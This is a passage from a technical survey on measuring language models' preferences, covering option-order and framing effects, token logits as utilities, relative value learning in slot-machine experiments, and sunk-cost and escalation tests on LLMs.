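A language model choosing between a bridge and a tunnel may answer differently depending on which the prompt lists first. This is a presentation effect, because the options are the same in both prompts. The choice can also change if the prompt labels the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B, or describes the same outcome as "200 of the 600 people will be saved" instead of "400 of the 600 people will die".

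The order in which a prompt lists options can produce choices that look history-dependent, even though that order isn't part of a project's history. If a prompt lists "finish the bridge" above "abandon the bridge", swapping the two lines doesn't change who began the bridge or what has happened since. The order of events is part of the history, since an agent that approved the bridge and then learned of a problem has a different history from one that learned of the problem first.

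### When first place looks like a preference

Suppose a model choosing between a bridge and a tunnel picks whichever option the prompt lists first 70% of the time. It chooses the bridge in 70% of runs if the bridge is listed first, and in 30% if the tunnel is. A tester who used only the bridge-first prompt would conclude that the model prefers the bridge, while one who used both prompts might conclude that its preference reverses.

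A model that picks the first-mentioned option in 70% of runs can appear attached to whatever it holds. In a path-reversal test, a tester would naturally write "Keep X, or swap it for Y and \$3?" when the model starts with X, and mention Y first when it starts with Y. The model then keeps its starting item in 70% of runs in both cases. If the tester mentions the swap first in half the runs, the model keeps its item half the time overall, and the apparent attachment disappears.

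To separate position from content, the tester asks each question in both orders and converts the results to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option. Let $c$ be the pull of the bridge's content relative to the tunnel's, and $b$ the pull of first place. Then

$$z_{\text{bridge first}} = b + c \qquad z_{\text{tunnel first}} = b - c$$

Half the difference between the two results is $c$, and half their sum is $b$. Suppose a model chooses the bridge 90% of the time when it is listed first and 60% when it is listed second. The log-odds of choosing the first-listed option are then 2.20 and −0.41, so $c$ is 1.30 and $b$ is 0.90. Without the position effect, this model would choose the bridge 79% of the time. Given two equally attractive options, it would choose the first 71% of the time.

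The correction assumes that being listed first adds the same amount in both orders. Two results can't test this, because a model with two unknowns can always fit them exactly. Estimating a single $b$ from many questions also assumes that $b$ is the same for every question. If the first option is always labeled A, $b$ combines a tendency to pick the first option with a tendency to answer "A". The tester can separate these by also running both orders with the labels swapped.

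A strong position effect can also hide a preference between the options. If the model picks the first option in all 100 runs of both orders, it may still lean toward the bridge, but the tester learns only that position matters more than content.

### Reading preferences from token probabilities

With an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, a researcher can read the probability of each answer directly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used this to measure attitudes to risk. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $u_i$, called a logit, and selects one with probability

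$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the selection more or less random.

This is the same formula as in conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice. In that model, each option has a systematic utility plus a random error, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that a language model's selection rule is equivalent to picking the token with the highest $u_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and follow a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel. For a given $\varepsilon_i$, the probability that every other token has a lower total is a product of Gumbel probabilities. Averaging that product over all values of $\varepsilon_i$ gives the formula above. It follows that

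$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}$$

Researchers can read the utility gap on the right from an open-weight model in one step, whereas economists have to estimate it from people's choices.

The equivalence holds for any choice of token, even between "color" and "colour". It gives logits the mathematical role of utilities but doesn't show that they measure how much a model values anything. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the models' choices met six conditions for a stable preference. They gave 12 models pairs of investment portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%, and asked for an immediate answer of A or B. Seven models were open-weight, and five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the proprietary models, the researchers mostly estimated probabilities from repeated answers.

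| Condition | What the test checks | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the permitted labels | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | It treats two identical portfolios alike | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | It favors a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through indifference | 1.00 | 1.00 |
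| Transitivity | If it favors X over Y and Y over Z, it favors X over Z | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio doesn't change the odds between the first two | 0.12 | 0.92 |

Eleven of the 12 models scored above 0.95 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.86. Choosing at random would score about 0.5. But ten of the 12 scored below 0.3 for reflexivity, which tests choices between two identical portfolios. A model that picks the first option 70% of the time would score 0.6. Many models also scored low for independence, where a score of 0.5 means that adding an inferior portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three.

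These results are compatible because Buchanan and Foster corrected for position before they scored transitivity. The models rank portfolios consistently once the position effect is removed, but a tester who used only one order might find more cycles. "Completeness" also has a narrower meaning here than in the money-pump arguments. A model with a preferential gap between two portfolios would still answer A or B, so it would count as complete.

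Buchanan and Foster's data suggest that position can affect choices between portfolios that differ, although they write that the effect appears only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence. They counted how often the seven open-weight models chose the same position in both orders, which means position decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had equal estimated utility.

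To measure attitudes to risk, they fitted the utility function

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\beta$ the aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). For example, one portfolio might return 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. Qwen's fitted values are 5.6 for the safer portfolio and 8.8 for the riskier one, so it favors the riskier one. Ministral's are 4.5 and 0.1, so it favors the safer one.

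Rewording the question changed some of these estimates as much as switching models did. When the researchers listed the same numbers in a compact format, Ministral's $\beta$ fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and Llama 3.1 (8B)'s fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. Gemma 4 (31B)'s stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 for all three wordings. Balancing the order of the options doesn't remove an effect of wording, because both orders use the same words.

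### Close choices on a shopping site

Position also matters when language models act as agents. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials in which 17 models shopped on a simulated website. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add one product to its cart.

With the original ratings and prices, viewing order significantly affected only four models. When the two products had the same rating, it affected 13, and all but one of these favored the product they viewed second. The number was still 13 when the prices were also equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 11 percentage points less likely to choose a product if it viewed it first when only the ratings were equal, and 47 points less likely when the prices were equal too. This fits the finding that position matters most in close choices, but not every model followed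 this pattern. The effect for Claude Sonnet 4 shrank from 38 points to 24, and GPT-4.1 Nano favored the first product by about 90 points in every condition. In a comparison group of 30 people, who saw only the original ratings and prices, viewing order had a nonsignificant effect of 4 points.

Viewing order is harder to classify than the order of options in a list. The agent observes one page and then the other, so the order is part of its history, even though it learns the same facts either way. A choice that changes with viewing order is therefore history-dependent, but it probably doesn't reflect a preference for products seen last. The agent may favor the second product because that page is closer to the end of the model's context, or because it can buy that product without switching tabs. A tester could check both explanations by having the agent finish on a neutral page that lists the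 two products in random order, each with its own purchase button.

Cherep and colleagues also added messages to the product pages, such as "This product is a best seller!" When ratings and prices were equal, these messages raised GPT-4o's probability of choosing a product by 62 points on average. The change could be a reasonable response, because a best-seller message can be evidence of quality and another message, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", changes what the customer gets.

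### Answer scales and framing

The range of permitted answers can also affect what a model seems to prefer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between human answers from different countries.

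Averages can obscure the effects of option order. *Stance Drift* (2026) reversed the usual order of options, which runs from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and a summary measure of models' answers moved only from 0.570 to 0.584. The more detailed results showed an effect of position.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. When GPT-4o had to favor one country on a four-point scale, it again showed unequal preferences. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair of countries.

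This suggests that a forced choice can make indifference look like a preference. But GPT-4o might also have learned that "No preference" is the acceptable answer to such questions, and give that answer even if it would favor one country in practice. Adding a small advantage to one option would help distinguish these explanations, as the \$3 payment does in a path-reversal test. If GPT-4o is indifferent between saving ten people in one country and ten in the other, it should always choose to save eleven people in either country over ten in the other. Khan and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

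A framing effect occurs when different descriptions of the same outcome lead to different choices. In the classic experiments, people tend to avoid risk when they read about lives saved and to accept it when they read about lives lost. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on five management decisions, each described in different ways. The models shifted in the opposite direction from people, by an average of about a third of the answer scale. Five decisions are a small sample, but all seven models shifted this way. A tester who looked only for the human pattern could wrongly conclude that framing has no effect on these models.

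A frame can also change a model's beliefs about the outcomes. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The tester should say "exactly", or give both numbers in each version and change only their order.

### A noisy preference or none

The effects of option order and wording have two possible explanations. A model may have a stable preference that position and wording partly obscure, or it may have no preference apart from the presentation, so that each prompt produces its own. Khan and colleagues lean toward the second view and describe models' answers as largely constructed in response to how researchers ask.

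Averaging a model's choices over both option orders gives a number whether the model has a stable preference or the presentation creates one, so the average alone isn't enough to tell which is true. If the preference is stable, the average should stay about the same when the tester changes the labels or wording, and it should predict the model's choices in new comparisons. If the presentation creates the preference, each wording should give a different average. A model that responds only to position would average 50% for every pair.

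The portfolio results are better evidence that models rank portfolios consistently than that they trade risk against return at a consistent rate. Under all three wordings, the open-weight models always favored a portfolio with higher return and lower risk, and their transitivity scores were at least 0.89. But the wording strongly affected how much extra return Llama 3.1 (8B) and Ministral required for more risk, and only slightly affected how much Gemma 4 required. The two interpretations may therefore each be right about different models.

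*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), a study of people's choices, quotes an old warning by Davidson and Marschak that treating every inconsistent choice as indifference would make indifference "all-pervasive". A tester can instead check for indifference separately by slightly improving one option, as in the example of the eleven lives.

### What longer reasoning changes

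If position effects are noise that careful reasoning removes, longer reasoning should shrink them without changing the estimated preference. If the model constructs its preference as it answers, reasoning may change the preference too. Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. The position effects below are in log-odds, and a positive value means a bias toward the first option.

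| Model | Position effect, immediate answer | Position effect, with reasoning | Risk aversion $\beta$, immediate answer | Risk aversion $\beta$, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.17 | 2.63 | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.38 | 1.52 | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.72 | 2.13 | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.30 | −1.14 | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

Given two equally good portfolios, Llama would pick the first 54% of the time when it answered immediately and 93% of the time after reasoning. Reasoning also made Llama more sensitive to returns, but its preference for the first option grew more. Being listed first had the same effect on its choices as about 4.5 percentage points of extra return without reasoning and 14 with it. Across these four models, position effects grew and risk aversion changed, contrary to both predictions of the noise account.

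Those were small models following an instruction to explain themselves. Results are more mixed for models trained to reason. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that their accuracy depended less on where the relevant document appeared among several. But that task has a correct answer, so a model can check its work, which it can't do in the same way when choosing between risk and return. In the shopping experiment, viewing order had no significant effect on OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 when ratings and prices were equal, but it had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model.

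In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original research design and a version with a deliberate flaw. They often picked the original when the two were shown in one order but not the other. To check whether these correct answers were lucky guesses, the researchers looked at the models' explanations. The more capable models identified the flaw in more than 86% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92%. So the models usually had a good reason for their correct choices, but option order affected whether they chose correctly. Several also reasoned for longer and were less confident when the original came second.

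Option order can affect how long a model reasons, so a correlation between longer reasoning and less bias is weak evidence that longer reasoning reduces bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) found such a correlation for Claude Opus 4.7 in eight of nine estimation questions, where the bias came from the model's values rather than option order. But most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side their values disfavored. That starting point could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias.

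A tester can avoid this problem by setting the amount of reasoning in advance, but has to check that the setting works. Kraishan compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, across 30 decisions and 12,350 calls. The reasoning models were no less biased, and no model's bias reliably fell as it used more reasoning tokens. However, the range of reasoning lengths was narrow. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded the lower limit. The experiment therefore can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

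## Values learned relative to the alternatives

An agent that learns from experience might remember how much reward an option gave, or only whether it gave more or less than the option offered with it. Psychologists use the term "relative valuation" for judging options by such comparisons instead of by the amounts.

Suppose an agent chooses many times between option A, which gives a reward of 60, and option B, which gives 50. In other rounds, it chooses between C, which gives 40, and D, which gives 30. It sees both rewards every time and soon learns to take A over B and C over D. A tester then offers it B and C together for the first time. An agent that learned the size of each reward takes B and gets 50. An agent that learned only which option was better in each pair takes C and gets 40, because C was the better option in its pair and B was the worse one in its own.

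B's payoff has always been 50 and C's has always been 40, so only the options they were paired with can explain a choice of C. The tester can confirm this by pairing C with A and B with D in another run, so that C always loses and B always wins. Both agents should then choose B. Neither B's nor C's payoff record changes between runs, so this is a matched-state test.

An agent can also combine amounts and comparisons. A common model of this gives each payoff the value

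$$v = (1-\omega)\,x_{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x_{\text{rel}}$$

Here $x_{\text{abs}}$ is the payoff's position in the whole range the agent has seen, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. $x_{\text{rel}}$ is its position within its own pair, and $\omega$ is the weight on the comparison.

| Option | Payoff | $x_{\text{abs}}$ | $x_{\text{rel}}$ | Value if $\omega = 0.1$ | Value if $\omega = 0.4$ |
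|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 40 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| D | 30 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent switches from B to C when $\omega$ rises above 0.25.

Relative valuation can be sensible. If A is only ever offered with B, and C with D, the agent only needs to know which option in each pair is better. *Human value learning and representation reflects rational adaptation to task demands* argues that people adapt to their task in this way. But relative valuation can lead to worse choices when options appear in new combinations. In an experiment by Hayes and Wedell, people preferred an option that had been the better of its pair to one that paid \$15 more on average but had been the worse of its pair.

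### Slot machines with a complete record

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, adapted that experiment for language models. They described eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, with average payoffs of \$15 and \$18, \$21 and \$24, \$27 and \$30, and \$33 and \$36. They told the model to maximize its total payoff. It played each pair five times and saw what both machines paid each time. In a transfer test, it then chose once between the machines in every possible pair, without seeing the results. Every prompt included the full record of payoffs, so the model didn't have to remember anything.

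The researchers ran this game 30 times with each of four models, all now several generations old. By the fifth attempt, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the better machine of a pair only 71% of the time and Llama-2-13B only 58%, so the main analysis covers the other two models, GPT-4 Turbo (99%) and Llama-2-70B (82%).

The revealing choices in the transfer test were between a machine that had been the worse of its pair and a lower-paying machine that had been the better of a different pair. The choice between the \$21 machine and the \$18 machine is one example. The table shows how often each model chose the higher-paying machine. The figures for machines \$3 apart are averages over three such choices.

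| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, \$3 apart | GPT-4 Turbo, \$15 apart | Llama-2-70B, \$3 apart | Llama-2-70B, \$15 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain record | 14% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| Record states the difference in each round | 3% | 63% | 13% | 20% |
| Record lists each payoff on its own line | 82% | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Model first rates its feelings about both machines | 26% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Model first estimates both payoffs | 92% | 100% | 84% | 97% |

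With the plain record, GPT-4 Turbo usually chose the past winner when the payoffs were close, but took the higher-paying machine when the gap was \$15. Llama-2-70B showed no significant bias overall. But when the record included comparisons, such as one machine having delivered "4 dollars more" than the other, it took the \$18 machine over the \$33 machine in 24 of 30 games. These comparisons added no information, since the model could have subtracted the payoffs itself.

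Habit can't explain the bias, because the prompts didn't tell the models which machines they had chosen before.

### Five tasks and a fitted learner

*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025) is a larger study by the same researchers, revised from *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024). It tested four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral 8x7B) on five slot-machine tasks from human experiments. Stating the differences in the record raised the share of correct choices in the learning phase from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered it in the transfer test from 77.1% to 73.4%. Relative valuation predicts both changes, because knowing which options won in the past helps with familiar pairs but can mislead in new ones.

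Hayes and colleagues measured the bias by comparing how often the models chose past winners with how often a perfect payoff maximizer would. The models chose them more often than the maximizer would in two of the five tasks with the plain record, and in four when the record stated the differences. The remaining task could hardly have revealed a bias, because it never offered a choice between a past winner and a higher-paying past loser.

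GPT-4 was the most accurate model in the transfer test, at 84.7%, but had the strongest bias. In a simpler game with two pairs, it chose the \$21 machine over the \$18 machine once in 57 attempts.

Even within a pair, the models could favor the machine that won more often over the one that paid more on average. In one task, a machine always paid \$26, while its partner paid \$27 four times out of five and \$12 otherwise. The partner won most rounds but averaged only \$24. The models still tended to favor it, as people sometimes do. The researchers therefore defined past winners in all five tasks as the machines that had won most often.

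They also fitted simple learning models to the choices. After each payoff, such a learner moves its estimate $Q$ of a machine's value part of the way toward $v$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(v - Q)$$

Learners that gave comparisons some weight usually fitted best in four of the five tasks. The average $\omega$ was 0.11 with the plain record and 0.26 with stated differences. A value of 0.26 is just enough to make a learner choose C over B in the example above.

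The fitted learners also had a confirmation bias. Their learning rate $\alpha$ averaged about 0.5 when a chosen machine paid more than expected or a rejected one paid less, and below 0.2 for the opposite surprises. In one task, every machine paid either one point or nothing. A learner that already favors one machine gives extra weight to that machine's one-point payouts and to zeros from the machine paired with it. It can therefore overestimate a past winner and underestimate a better-paying past loser, even if $\omega$ is zero. Learners without relative valuation fitted best only in this task.

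A good fit doesn't show that a language model learns in this way. The fitted learner updates a stored number after each round, whereas the language model has the whole record available each time it chooses. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) reports that language models and people both gave rare events too little weight on average in repeated choices with feedback, but for different reasons. The models relied heavily on the latest outcomes, while people responded in more sophisticated ways.

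### A mistaken estimate or a liking for past winners?

An agent may choose C over B because it wrongly believes that C has the higher average payoff, or because it prefers C for having been better than its alternatives in earlier choices, even though it knows that B's average is higher. Asking the agent to state each option's average payoff before it chooses helps to distinguish these explanations. If it says that C's average is higher, it has a mistaken belief. If it gives the right averages and still chooses C, it seems to prefer options that were better than their alternatives in the past. If it gives the right averages and chooses B, its earlier choices of C probably came from not working out the payoffs.

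The last row of the slot-machine table comes close to this test. When the models first estimated how much each machine would pay, they took the higher-paying one in most of the close choices, so any liking for past winners was usually too weak to outweigh \$3. Rating their feelings about the machines first had much less effect, so writing something about both machines before choosing wasn't enough to remove the bias. The feelings ratings also favored past winners, but the models could have based them on the same comparisons that biased their choices.

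However, asking for estimates in dollars may also make a model focus more on dollars when it chooses. To check this, a tester could ask for the estimates in a separate conversation. If the estimates are correct but the model still favors past winners, it can work out the payoffs but doesn't choose based on them. It might be ignoring the payoffs, or it might have a preference that outweighs them, so the tester should also try putting the correct averages in the prompt.

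The models were also instructed to maximize total payoff, so a model that followed this instruction perfectly would never act on a liking for past winners. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well the models carried out the task than of what they would prefer if free to choose.

Hayes and colleagues also examined the final layer of Gemma-7b, a small Google model trained only to predict text. They tested whether the activity of each of the layer's 3,072 units tracked the difference in payoff between the two machines on offer or the difference in their past ranking. With the plain record, 19% of units tracked payoff and 3% tracked ranking. With stated differences, 2% tracked payoff and 72% tracked ranking.

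Gemma-7b may still have represented the payoffs in earlier layers and chosen the past winner anyway. The final layer is where the model's next word is determined, and with stated differences the model chose the past winner 91% of the time. That alone would make activity in the final layer follow past ranking, so this result doesn't establish that the model had lost the payoff information.

### What starlings remember

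Experiments on starlings illustrate a preference without a mistaken belief. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) describes birds that learned how long they had to wait for food after pecking various signals. In one setting, the wait was 5 seconds after signal A and 10 seconds after B. In another, it was 10 seconds after C and 20 seconds after D. The signals appeared one at a time, so the birds made no choices during training.

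When the birds later had to choose between B and C, they preferred C, although both meant a wait of 10 seconds. They also preferred A to C, so the length of the wait mattered as well as the ranking. After other training in which C meant a wait of 14 seconds and D one of 28, the birds were indifferent between B and C, so C's better ranking offset about four extra seconds of waiting. Birds that met the 10-second and 14-second signals in the same setting preferred the shorter wait, so they could tell the two waits apart.

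Kacelnik and colleagues report that the birds valued a signal differently depending on what it had appeared alongside, but expected the same wait regardless. Not all animals seem to keep both kinds of information. According to *Bumblebees retrieve only the ordinal ranking of foraging options*, bees comparing flowers from separate settings use only how each flower ranked in its own setting.

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) found that starlings' choices could look irrational because training had left the birds in different states of hunger. Tests on language models can avoid this complication, because a model doesn't get hungry and a tester can give it exactly the same record before every choice.

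The choice between B and C suggests a better test for language models, in which both options pay the same. One of the five slot-machine tasks already included such choices. Three of its machines paid \$50 on average. Two were the best in their groups, while the third was grouped with a machine that paid \$86. However, Hayes and colleagues left choices between equally good machines out of their accuracy figures.

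A tester could state that two machines each pay exactly \$50 every time, leave out the instruction to maximize payoff, and vary only which one used to win. If the model reliably favors the past winner, the tester can measure the preference by raising the other machine's payoff, as with the payment in a path-reversal test. If the tester didn't state that the payoffs are fixed, a model could reasonably expect the past winner to do better in future.

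### Would newer models show the bias?

No one appears to have repeated the pairing and transfer test on models from 2025 or 2026. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It had 20 models choose between gambles, and either stated the odds or gave the model a record of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble.

The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose almost like a perfect payoff maximizer when the prompt stated the odds. Their choices changed only moderately when they had to work from records instead, with Gemini's changing the most. The choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1 changed much more. Smaller open-weight models, even those with reasoning training, also moved further from maximizing payoffs when they had only records.

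Ge and colleagues never moved a gamble from one pair to another, so their experiment can't show whether models value a gamble relative to its alternatives. But it does test whether a model can work out from a list of past payoffs which option pays more. If the older models chose past winners because they didn't work this out, the leading reasoning models should show much less bias, since they can estimate the payoffs before answering. The original prompts told models to answer without explaining.

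*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models tend to maximize expected gains even when not told to. A preference for past winners could therefore go unnoticed when the payoffs differ, which is another reason to test for it with equal payoffs.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) points in the other direction. It found that context shifted models' choices in predictable ways, and that the frontier models in its sample were the most sensitive. One explanation it offers is that models infer from the context what the user believes and wants. A record that repeatedly marks which machine won might suggest that the user cares about winning, and a capable model could choose the past winner for that reason. It would estimate the payoffs correctly but be mistaken about what the user wants. A tester can check for this by adding that the user cares only about the total number of dollars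 and seeing whether the model still chooses the past winner.

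## Sunk costs and persistence in failing courses of action

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that an agent has already spent and can't recover. The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action that has started to fail. Either could come from a history-dependent preference, such as the builder's dislike of abandoning its own bridge.

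### Experiments on people

Barry Staw introduced the standard test of escalation in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Participants played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Some chose which of two divisions should get \$10 million for research, learned how that division had done over the next five years, and then divided another \$20 million between the two. Others made only the second decision, after reading that a predecessor had made the first. People gave the original division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

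People who chose a failing division and people who inherited one faced the same decision, so comparing them comes close to a matched-state test. But those who chose the division may already have been more hopeful about it.

In one experiment in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) varied how much people paid for the same season ticket at a university theater. Buyers either paid the normal \$15 or got an unexpected discount of \$2 or \$7. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season. The discounts were assigned at random, so the difference can't be due to keener theatergoers paying more.

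### When persistence makes sense

Spending on a project usually reduces the cost of finishing it. Suppose a bridge costs 100 units to build and is worth 60. Nobody should start it, but once someone has spent 70 units, finishing costs only 30 more and is worthwhile. An agent that inherited the same partly built bridge should finish it too, so this kind of persistence doesn't depend on history.

The past can also contain information about the chance of success. A decision to invest suggests that somebody once had good reasons for it. Failure is informative too, and often favors giving up. Suppose a leak is equally likely to be in either of two pipes, and each inspection of the leaking pipe finds the leak 20% of the time. After ten unsuccessful inspections of the first pipe, the probability that it contains the leak is

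$$\frac{0.8^{10}}{0.8^{10} + 1} \approx 0.10$$

An engineer who only wants to find the leak should have switched to the second pipe long ago. Digging a tunnel is different because each day's digging builds on the last, so ten days without a breakthrough may mean that one is near.

Reputation is a third reason to persist. A builder known for abandoning bridges may lose future contracts, and a manager who admits a mistake may lose their job. The state then includes who began the project. A tester who wants to exclude this motive can say that nobody will learn who made the original decision.

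### A language model as investor

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted Staw's test for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in four studies with 6,500 trials in total. The first followed the original design, with 500 trials in each condition.

| Who made the first investment | How that division then performed | Average amount it received out of the new \$20 million |
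|---|---|---|
| The model | Badly | \$4.65 million |
| A predecessor | Badly | \$5.18 million |
| The model | Well | \$14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Well | \$14.19 million |

The large funding gap between divisions that performed well and those that performed badly is a reasonable response to their prospects. Responsibility had a small effect in the opposite direction from Staw's result. The model gave a failing division about half a million dollars less if it had chosen that division itself. However, in the responsibility condition, the prompt also told the model that its job depended on sound judgment, which may have made it more cautious.

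In the second study's 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone. In 500 of them, the vice president wanted to put more money into a division that had done badly, and the model never supported this. The results for the other conditions are hard to interpret because the paper describes its measure sometimes as support for the vice president's plan and sometimes as support for escalation.

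Escalation appeared in the third study, in which two copies of the model discussed the second investment over three rounds of messages. In every trial, the first investment had gone badly. The pair escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials when one copy made the decision and the other only advised, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when they decided jointly as equals. Barkett and colleagues conclude that discussion between equals may amplify the bias instead of correcting it.

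The study's reported figures are inconsistent, though. The paper gives the average share that went to the consumer products division as 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, the same numbers as the escalation rates. It then gives the overall average as 48.7%, when groups of these sizes would average about 73%. At least one figure must be wrong, so the result needs checking against the original data. Even if the escalation rates are correct, they might arise because two agents that have to agree settle on whatever one of them proposes first.

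In the fourth study, o4-mini played a vice president who had supported one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while a rival was gaining momentum. The vice president was also going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay, and held stock options tied to the division. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the declining division an average of 69% of a \$50 million budget.

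This is weak evidence of a sunk cost effect. The stock options would have given even a newly hired character a financial reason to support the division. The prompt also presented the character as a leader facing sunk costs and concerned about reputation, so the model may have been acting out the story the prompt suggested. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split of the money, but they had no control group in which the character had the same options and no past with the division, so the study can't show how much the twenty years mattered.

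### Changing one's own decision or someone else's

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 30 biases, with 1,000 tests for each bias. Its escalation test describes a past management decision and gives evidence that it was wrong. The model then states, on a scale from 0% to 100%, how strongly it intends to change the decision. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to someone else.

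The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. For example, a model would score 0.12, which was GPT-4o's average, if it were 44% inclined to change its own decision and 50% inclined to change another person's. GPT-4o scored 0.60 for anchoring, in which an arbitrary number in the question influences an estimate, and 0.48 for framing. The averages across all 20 models were 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing.

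GPT-4o was therefore slightly more reluctant to reverse its own decisions. This may reflect a belief that its own decisions are usually better founded. The test also doesn't vary how much anyone has spent. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reused this set of tests and listed sunk cost among the biases it covers. That label is misleading, because a model could score high on the escalation test and still ignore sunk costs.

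### An effect of zero

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B to decide whether to continue a failing business project. Half of the prompts included a sentence about earlier investment in the project, and the other half left it out. The sunk cost effect is the difference between the two halves in how often the model chose to continue.

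Bose measured the sunk cost effect under twelve conditions, with 160 answers in each. The project was either a textbook example or an invented one, the prompt either named the psychological effect or didn't, and the model had no assigned personality, an agreeable one or a skeptical one. The effect was 0.000 in nine conditions and between -0.019 and 0.019 in the other three. Bose compares this with a human effect of about 0.35. He also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk cost effects in eight models.

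However, in Bose's prompts, continuing has poor prospects and abandoning the project is more cost-effective, which may hide any effect of sunk costs. As in the bridge example, a small penalty for abandoning an earlier investment can't change the choice when abandoning is clearly better. To detect the penalty, the tester would need to make the two options nearly equal. The comparison with people is also limited, because the figure of 0.35 summarizes earlier studies and people might respond differently to these prompts.

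The sunk cost result is more informative because the same model did show other biases. When the prompt didn't say what the study was about, gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the sure option, whether the outcomes were framed as gains or losses. When the prompt named the framing effect, the model chose the sure option more often for gains than for losses, as people do, by 62 percentage points in the textbook scenario and 79 in an invented one. Naming the sunk cost effect had no such influence, perhaps because the prompts made the right answer so clear.

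In Bose's anchoring experiment, arbitrary numbers in the prompt did not affect the model's estimates of quantities it had information about. But when it estimated quantities that Bose had invented, its answers stayed very close to the number in the prompt. That number was the only information it had, so relying on it may have been reasonable, even though it resembles a bias.

### Persistence in a task with goals

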